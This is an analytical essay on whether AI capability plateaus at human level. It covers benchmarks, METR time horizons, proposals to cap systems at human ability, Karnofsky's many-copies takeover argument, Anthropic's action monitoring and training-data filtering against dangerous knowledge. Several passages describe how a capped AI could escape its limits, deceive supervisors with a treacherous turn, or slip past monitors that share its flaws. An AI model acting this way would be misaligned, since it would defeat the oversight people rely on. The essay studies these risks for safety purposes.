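Chaos would matter more if people were thoroughly unpredictable, since a system working with them could then anticipate very little. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim of human unpredictability clearly false, because some human behavior is predictable long in advance. For example, a commuter who takes the 8:15 train will probably still take it next month.

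Chaos therefore rules out superhuman performance on some tasks, but mainly those that people also do very badly. It is no reason to expect AI performance to stop at the level of a good doctor or engineer.

### Tasks with a best possible result

Some tasks besides noughts and crosses have a best possible result. In multiplying two numbers, for example, a machine can beat a competent person only by being faster. But most paid work, such as a legal brief or a bridge design, can nearly always be made better or cheaper, and nobody knows how good the best possible version would be.

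Tests have a maximum score, which can make progress look as if it is stopping when it isn't. The blog post *performance trends in ai* (2017) originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, but later carried a correction. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as it approaches that limit. A better measure near the top is $-\log_{10}(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy. It equals 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%, so each tenfold cut in errors counts as the same amount of progress, although accuracy rises by 9 percentage points in the first step and only 0.9 in the second. On this measure, performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, improved roughly steadily from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

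The same illusion could arise today with any test on which models score above 95%. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that benchmark scores in general can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are, which would make them useless for deciding whether progress is "hitting the wall". This holds for most percentages, but not for scores with a natural unit, such as hours of work.

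### Experiments, data, chips and power

Developers might also run short of training text, chips, electricity, or time to run experiments, which even clever researchers cannot skip entirely.

Some of the recent speed of AI progress probably comes from a source that will run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that the length of software tasks that models can handle had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had only recently begun to devote a lot of compute to reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 by reassigning chips. Once the share reaches half, reassignment can at most double it, and further growth requires new chips.

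METR's researchers looked for such obstacles inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. They had little confidence in this conclusion because their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes.

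Compute seems to be scarce at OpenAI, but coding agents seem able to partly replace it. In a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. Researchers probably wouldn't offer that much if they thought compute was the only thing holding them back.

Shortages of chips or electricity can slow AI development. But the supply of either is unrelated to how skilled human professionals are, so it would be a coincidence if a shortage stopped progress at exactly that level.

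### Whether machines pause at human level

The history of particular skills, such as chess, offers a rough check on whether AI stops improving at human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that computer chess took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level. It then kept improving for about 11 more years. Chess ratings have no maximum, so a stop at the level of the champions would be easy to see. The highest human rating on record, 2882, is probably due in part to computers, because top players study with them.

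AI took more than 30 years to cross the human performance range in Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and programs kept improving for the three years between then and the study. In image classification, AI went from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's in three years and continued to improve for five more, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). AI Impacts estimates that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

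So machines in these records did not typically pause at human level. They usually spent years or decades within the human range and then surpassed the best people. But the selection of skills may hide such pauses. The AI Impacts prompt, quoted in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project it inspired, was about skills "where machines have surpassed humans", so a skill at which machines had stalled just below the best people would never have made the list. The four records also come from games and a labeled photo collection, where programs can get exact feedback on how well they did. They are good evidence that nothing special happens at human level when feedback is plentiful, but weak evidence about everything else.

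### Where systems stood in November 2026

Language models have most clearly reached the top of a test in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6%. Few if any mathematicians could match that score alone, because the problems come from many specialties.

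ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra's score depends on its harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using a Standard harness that lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did.

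OpenAI says the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tripled in July after the company changed two harness settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the model's context. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

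The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because rivals can't use OpenAI's version. The higher score may be fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing these games remembers what happened a minute ago. It is also the better measure of capability, because it reflects better elicitation. Neither score proves general intelligence, and ARC Prize cautions that closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

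METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. The tasks are mostly programming problems. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that were long enough.

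Two recent analyses suggest how far these numbers can be trusted. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, accounted for the uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, which often rest on a few attempts or a guess. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a given model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier than tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive than the earlier ones.

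Estimates based on actual work at the AI companies are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay published in November, uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their systems can complete with 80% success. It adjusts the OpenAI figure upward to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

| Task | Result | Compared with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
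| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Above nearly any individual | Entrepreneur |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Above | Live Science |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | Near, but below | ARC Prize |
| METR's tasks, 50% success | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) | Near | Cotra |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | About 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) | Near | *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* |
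| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% done unaided | Below | OpenAI |
| Real company tasks, 80% success | About 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google | Below | *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* |
| Designing AI evaluations | None useful to METR's staff | Below | Newsroom America |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Worse than people | Below | Newsroom America |

The label "near" for METR's tasks is a judgment call. People failed some of these tasks too, so an agent that fails half the time may be closer to human performance than its failure rate suggests. ErnestScribbler finds that counting people's failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The two readings are also from early in the year, and METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

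Part of the gap between the test and the workplace depends on whose time is measured. METR times a generally skilled programmer, but a specialist who knows the company's code may finish up to ten times faster, so the same job would count as a shorter task. This difference is too small to explain the whole gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that current 80% horizons, extrapolated from benchmarks, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

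### What uneven performance means for "across tasks"

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived". The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a newer example from late November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

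If "across tasks" means every task, current systems do not outperform people, as a single row of the table shows. If it means most tasks in a large collection, the answer depends on who chooses them, and benchmark builders favor tasks that a computer can grade. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the tasks in its original measurement came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task.

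OpenAI's figures show this unevenness within a single job. Its agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needs one task of each kind and failures are independent, the agent has a 0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 7%, chance of finishing it alone. The agent can still be very useful if a person steps in where it is weak, which fits OpenAI's remark that people remain central to the work.

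Task length affects agents' success less than it would if they failed at a steady rate per hour of work. At a steady rate, 46% success on tasks of about three hours would imply 80% success at about 50 minutes and 21% at six hours. In fact, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after the generous adjustment, and they succeed on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. They therefore fail short tasks more often than a steady rate predicts, and long ones less often. We would expect this pattern if agents fail at some kinds of work whatever the length and rarely fail at others.

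The weak areas may still improve. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason not to rule this out, since its predecessor's low score turned out to depend heavily on two settings. But anyone who claims that AI will soon outperform people in general has to explain how the lowest scores in the table will rise, and high scores in mathematics aren't enough to explain that.

### Fast and slow forecasts

The most alarming forecasts of late 2026 draw on METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, also with wide uncertainty. An intelligence explosion would need that effect to keep compounding.

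Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario AI 2027, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Both are among the most worried people in a small community, and even there most people expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower progress, with a median of three years to AGI from early 2026.

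Some of the evidence for the earliest dates is weak. METR warned that the index of progress may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it, whereas *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

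Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought her guess was much too conservative. The original AI 2027 scenario had systems completing tasks of several months by now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks they manage in real work.

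A hundredfold gap, or between six and seven doublings, may not take long to close. If horizons in real work doubled every four months, as on METR's recent trend, they would close it in a little over two years. At the older rate of seven months, it would take nearly four. More importantly, the essay claims that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than either rate. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

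OpenAI's agents improved quickly at lower reliability. In March they completed 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. OpenAI warns that some of this improvement may reflect a change in what staff asked the agents to do. Taken at face value, the results show agents rapidly learning to do long tasks some of the time, but only slowly learning to do short ones nearly every time. Someone who can check the results and discard the failures, as a mathematician can with a proof, will see superhuman performance much sooner than someone who needs the first answer to be right.

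## Holding a general system at human level

If AI has no natural ceiling at human level, developers could try to impose one. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed giving a general system human limits in its hardware and judgment, so that it would be no more capable than an average person. They ran no experiments. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) later presented the idea as one of two long-term approaches to AI safety.

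### Artificial stupidity

The name comes from programs that make mistakes on purpose. Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that a machine posing as a person would have to get some sums wrong. Video game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that the player learns where the attack is coming from. These tricks hide an ability without removing it. For example, a chatbot that adds typing errors to its replies can still spell correctly.

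Trazzi and Yampolskiy's hardware limits are aimed at what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a mind that can do whatever a person can, only much faster.

A storage limit would keep the system from holding all human knowledge. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes. This limit would rule out today's leading models. At two bytes per weight, 10 gigabytes holds five billion weights, and many published models have hundreds of billions.

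A limit on working memory would keep the system from relating more facts at once than a person can. The system would hold only two or three pointers in working memory, each to one chunk in long-term storage, and it would read from that storage more slowly than people recall things. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that nobody has a clear estimate of how fast people recall things.

Built-in delays would keep the system from making decisions faster than people. It would need about a tenth of a second for a complex image, and its choices would follow Hick's law, which for $n$ equally likely options gives a decision time of

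$$T = a + b\log_2 n$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to human performance. Choosing among 64 options would add twice as much delay as choosing among 8, because the logarithms are 6 and 3.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy decided against slowing the processor to the frequency of brain waves, roughly 10 cycles a second. A conventional computer does far fewer things at once than a brain, so at that rate it would probably be too slow to respond in real time. They also considered capping operations per second at Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, 10<sup>17</sup>. That cap is 10 to 1,000 times the estimates from Moravec and Erdil, so a system could stay under it and still have the computing power of many brains. An algorithm better than the brain's could also do more with each operation.

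Even a system that ran at human speed might have much better ideas than people. Bostrom calls this quality superintelligence. To prevent it, Trazzi and Yampolskiy would build in human biases. They list 14, including those below. They warn only in general terms that some biases cause irrational behavior, but specific side effects are easy to imagine.

| Bias | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
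|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy (underestimating how hard a plan will be) | An attempted takeover fails | The system attempts one because it looks easy |
| Functional fixedness (seeing only the usual use of an object) | No hacking | No inventive engineering |
| Status quo and omission bias (preferring inaction) | Few drastic actions | No action in an emergency |
| Authority bias (trusting those in charge) | Conventional human values | Obedience to an impostor |
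| Confirmation bias (favoring evidence for existing beliefs) | A lasting belief in helping people | Lasting mistakes |
| Spotlight effect (overestimating how many people are watching) | Good behavior under light supervision | None, until the system learns how few are watching |

People have all of these biases, and some have still planned successful coups.

The system would also need to be unable to remove its own limits. Developers would forbid it to rewrite its code, and could encrypt the code to make this harder. They would also stop it from erasing its logs, so that supervisors could notice a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that the system couldn't persuade people to change its code, because its abilities would be no greater than a human's. This is probably the weakest step in the proposal, since human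 con artists regularly persuade people to hand over their savings.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that such a heavily restricted system might not have general intelligence at all. They say that they are assuming the first general system will imitate the brain with neural networks, and that their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

Developers also could not match human ability exactly. They would need a complete description of human limits, which would have to specify the questions a person could answer in a given time and the answers they would give. A program that could predict this could pass any Turing test, so writing the description is at least as hard as building a system that passes for human. Developers would have to settle for rough limits, and would need to know how much error they could tolerate.

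### Too much or too little

Bostrom thought the margin for error might be small. Danaher explains in his summary for the IEET that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its disabilities, for instance by buying computing power online. A safe setting exists only if the system can be useful without being able to remove the limit.

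The flaw-finding model is an awkward case because its useful skill is finding holes in server software, which enforces most of its limits. A setting that keeps it useful may also leave it good at escaping. A system that gives diet advice has much less use for the skills needed to escape, so its safe range should be wider.

Real systems have many abilities at different levels. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether this makes the right degree of stunting harder or easier to find. One compared an AI system to a brain on drugs, arguing that stimulants speed up everything, including things one would rather leave alone, whereas a tranquilizer reliably slows the whole brain. The reader concluded that targeted changes are difficult and that developers should slow the communication between all of a system's parts. Another thought the variety helps,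 because developers can set a separate limit for each ability and apply it only in some contexts.

Uneven abilities are a problem if the developer has only one control. Suppose a system programs better than 99% of professionals but plans projects only as well as a poor manager. A general slowdown that brought its programming down to average would probably leave its planning useless. Separate controls would avoid this only if the abilities can be separated. A third reader doubted that programming can be, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, and a system that had never seen a programming language might work out an equivalent.

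A single control could still work if it happened to weaken dangerous skills much more than useful ones. Recent tests give some idea of whether the controls on current models do this.

### Limits that operators can set now

Operators can't give a language model a human working memory, but they can limit how much it reads and writes, how much text it can consult at once, what it keeps between sessions, which tools it has, and how many copies run.

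*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how performance changes with the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The researchers gave five tests to six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had ten runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model learned whether its answer was right. Each run received the score of its best answer, which somewhat overstates the models' performance, because a user with no answer key wouldn't know which answer to pick.

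| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

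The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. Even so, the contrast with HealthBench is striking, since an operator could limit a medical assistant to 16,000 tokens and lose almost no performance. In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A token limit therefore seems to restrict long hacking jobs much more than medical advice, which is the kind of difference stunting requires, but unfortunately it also restricts research mathematics.

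Even a tight token budget doesn't hold a model at human level. Cutting the budget from five million tokens to 64,000 lowers its score on the expert questions by about 12 points, but a model could lose those points and still beat nearly anyone who took the exam. Token limits also become less effective over time, because newer models solved the hacking challenges with fewer tokens.

The other settings are easier to get around. The smallest context window among the six models was 200,000 tokens, but a run on SWE-Bench Pro could last for 30 million because compaction shortened the text whenever it passed 130,000. A short context limits how much a model can consider at once, but not how long it can work. Clearing the model's memory between sessions should hinder a plan that takes weeks, unless a user saves the notes and pastes them back in.

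A cap on the reasoning behind each reply has a similar weakness, because a model that hits the cap can continue its reasoning in the next reply. McFadyen and colleagues set theirs at 16,000 tokens, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. Taking away tools does more to limit what the system can do alone, but a model that cannot run code can still write commands for a person to run. Removing tools therefore protects better against a misbehaving system than against a malicious user.

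Limiting feedback looks more promising. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the model's score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. But the feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench.

An operator or regulator could also limit speed. Physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Close the Gates* (2023) calls for a limit on how fast a neural network runs, alongside a cap on its training compute. But a speed limit on each network does not restrict how many run side by side. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the work did best on expert and medical questions, and worst on tasks where the model has to keep working in the same computing environment. For self-contained questions, extra copies can partly make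 up for a tight limit on each copy.

### Many copies under the same ceiling

Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind. Each of the smaller minds could be within human limits.

A rough calculation shows how large such a group could be. The Reuters journalist Aditya Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Suppose that each agent were as good as one skilled researcher, worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, and thought five times as fast as a person. Together they would amount to

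$$30{,}000 \times \frac{168}{40} \times 5 = 630{,}000$$

researchers. A limit to human speed would cut this to 126,000, and a 40-hour week would cut it further to 30,000. None of these limits would make any single agent less intelligent.

The assumption that each agent equals a researcher is too generous today. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that this means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work is fully autonomous. Models have improved quickly at some of the necessary skills. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, their scores on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. But reproducing a study is much easier than thinking of one worth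 doing.

Duplication would reduce the total further. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they will often have the same idea. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the number of copies to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Speed and long hours do not cause overlap between copies, so their combined factor of 21 stays outside the power:

$$\text{output} = 30{,}000^{\lambda} \times 21$$

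With no duplication, $\lambda$ is 1 and the group does the work of 630,000 researchers. At 0.75 it produces about 48,000 times as much as one researcher, and at 0.5 about 3,600 times as much. The right value probably depends on the work. A thousand copies that each check a different program hardly overlap, while a thousand that look for the next big idea in machine learning might overlap a lot. Teams of people duplicate work too, so a fair comparison with a human laboratory would adjust for duplication in both groups.

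Bottlenecks also limit the gain from adding researchers. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and expects compute to become more important as other obstacles shrink. If a company's chips can run 1,000 large experiments a month, 630,000 researchers can choose better experiments than 1,000 researchers would, but they can't run more of them. The agents also need chips to run on.

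Figures from Anthropic suggest that a large gain in one activity can produce a much smaller gain in overall output. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) estimated the effect on a researcher's total output. One of its models is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula that weights each input by its share. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. METR's other models also give more than 2, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

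These losses are compatible with very different forecasts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction of research and companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

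### Whether human-level copies could cause a catastrophe

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems would not need to be more intelligent than people to overpower them. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have enough hardware to run, by his estimate, several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they could earn money, recruit human allies and secure their own computers.

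The number of copies depends on three quantities:

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, $r$ is the number of operations a copy needs per second, and $t$ is how long it runs. If training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and a copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> a second, which is Moravec's figure for the brain, the computation used in training could run about 320 million copies for a year, roughly the population of a large country. If training takes only a thousandth as much, it could run 320,000, roughly the workforce of a large company. The argument is therefore weaker if developers reach human level with less computation, at least until they buy more chips.

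One objection resembles James Bach's view that organizations are already more powerful than any individual. *When Machines Improve Machines*, by Vinding, cites the writer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, where large teams of people and computers design faster chips, which then help design the next ones. This has produced steady growth but no explosion. The example is good evidence against sudden self-improvement, but weaker evidence against Karnofsky's argument, which doesn't depend on it. Intel also has to hire people who could refuse to take part in a crime, while the owner of a group of AI copies can expand it as fast as they add chips.

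The economist Robin Hanson offers a different reason for optimism. As *Superintelligence 13* relates, he thinks people trust their neighbors mainly because they live under the same institutions, not because they share values. If AI systems also use those institutions to keep the peace among themselves, a large population of them need not act as one army. This is plausible for systems from many developers with different aims. It is less reassuring for copies of a single model, because every copy would share any flaw in the weights, and they might all respond to the same opportunity in the same way.

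Operators can also watch their agents. Anthropic screens every action on its platform before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that people see about 50 of the most serious. This is much closer supervision than employers have over their staff, but it depends almost entirely on automatic checks. If those checks used a model with the same flaw as the agents, they might miss what the agents were doing.

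The bottlenecks that slow research offer less protection against cyberattacks. The Next Web relays Anthropic's point that no amount of intelligence can reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use. But breaking into a thousand hospitals with a known method doesn't require decades of observation, and a thousand copies of a system could each attack one. Duplication among the copies would hardly matter either, because each would have a different target.

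Limiting the total number of copies, or the chips available to run them, would address Karnofsky's argument more directly than limiting how clever each copy is. A company can enforce such a limit on its own servers, but if a model's weights are public, the only way to enforce it is to control the hardware.

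## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Limits on tokens, tools and copies work only while somebody enforces them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, only the limits in the weights remain. One such limit is a lack of dangerous knowledge. A model that was never trained on text about dangerous viruses has no facts about them to reproduce, whoever runs it.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so it matters how much training it takes to restore a capability that the developer removed. This amount is called tamper resistance, and researchers measure it in tokens of text or in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

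### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, without affecting what else the models learned. They removed documents from the training data in two stages, because carefully checking hundreds of millions of documents would cost too much.

The first stage is a keyword search. Another language model compiled the keywords from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, and over 90% of documents passed this way. In the second stage, a small neural network trained on 198,184 labeled examples estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain unwanted material, and the software discards those above a threshold. A news story that mentions pathogens twice while describing hospital hygiene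 would go to the second stage and probably pass. The small network used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one control model on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the keyword search caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that had more scientific and instructional text. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the main phase in the same way but used both stages in the final phase, which removed 4.96% of its documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

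O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest one scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together, so the model has to assign the right answer a high probability without comparing it with the rest.

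The researchers tested general ability with 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They tested high-school and college biology separately, because a filter that removed too much would probably damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology first.

On the version without visible answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the control model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of unwanted subjects. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

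Filtering's advantage was much clearer in durability. When the researchers trained the models further on text about biological threats, the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

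Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect finding good text to be the harder part, because WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. That expectation is reasonable if the dangerous details are scattered or unpublished, but not if they are in a public database.

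### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering removed dangerous facts from the models, but they could still use those facts when a prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking helped. Models with both safeguards tended not to answer correctly even when given the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

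A model that repeats an abstract adds little danger, because a person who has already found the right paper can read it. The result is more worrying for stronger models. A small model can pick an answer out of one paragraph, but a system that reads thousands of pages might combine fifty papers into a plan its user could never have put together. The experiment didn't test whether a model could do this.

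The researchers also tried to misinform models, rather than just keep them ignorant, by training them on false biology. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. An article about a war may have one paragraph on a disease outbreak, and the filter has to either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article. Models can also learn from small fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

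In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. A classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

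They measured the effect as a slowdown:

$$S = \frac{C}{C^*}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C^*$ is the computation at which an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally well. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with placeholders. The placeholder model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

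The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and another AI model judged their written answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects.

The 7,000-fold slowdown overstates the protection because it reflects how little the model knows at the start, not how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. The placeholder model needed only about nine times as much as the document-filtered model.

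The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than the ones tested. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They also found that even a small increase in errors in an accurate classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly medical, but this also removes more useful text.

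Rathi and Radford found that token filtering with placeholders made models better at learning to refuse questions about the filtered subject, even though the models knew less about it. After training to refuse health questions, these models refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A model apparently needs only a little knowledge of medicine to notice that a question is about something unfamiliar.

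### Confining a subject to a removable part

Filtering training data can keep knowledge of virology out of a model, but a vaccine laboratory may need a model that has it. Training two separate models roughly doubles the cost. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use selective gradient masking (SGTM) to get versions with and without the knowledge from one training run.

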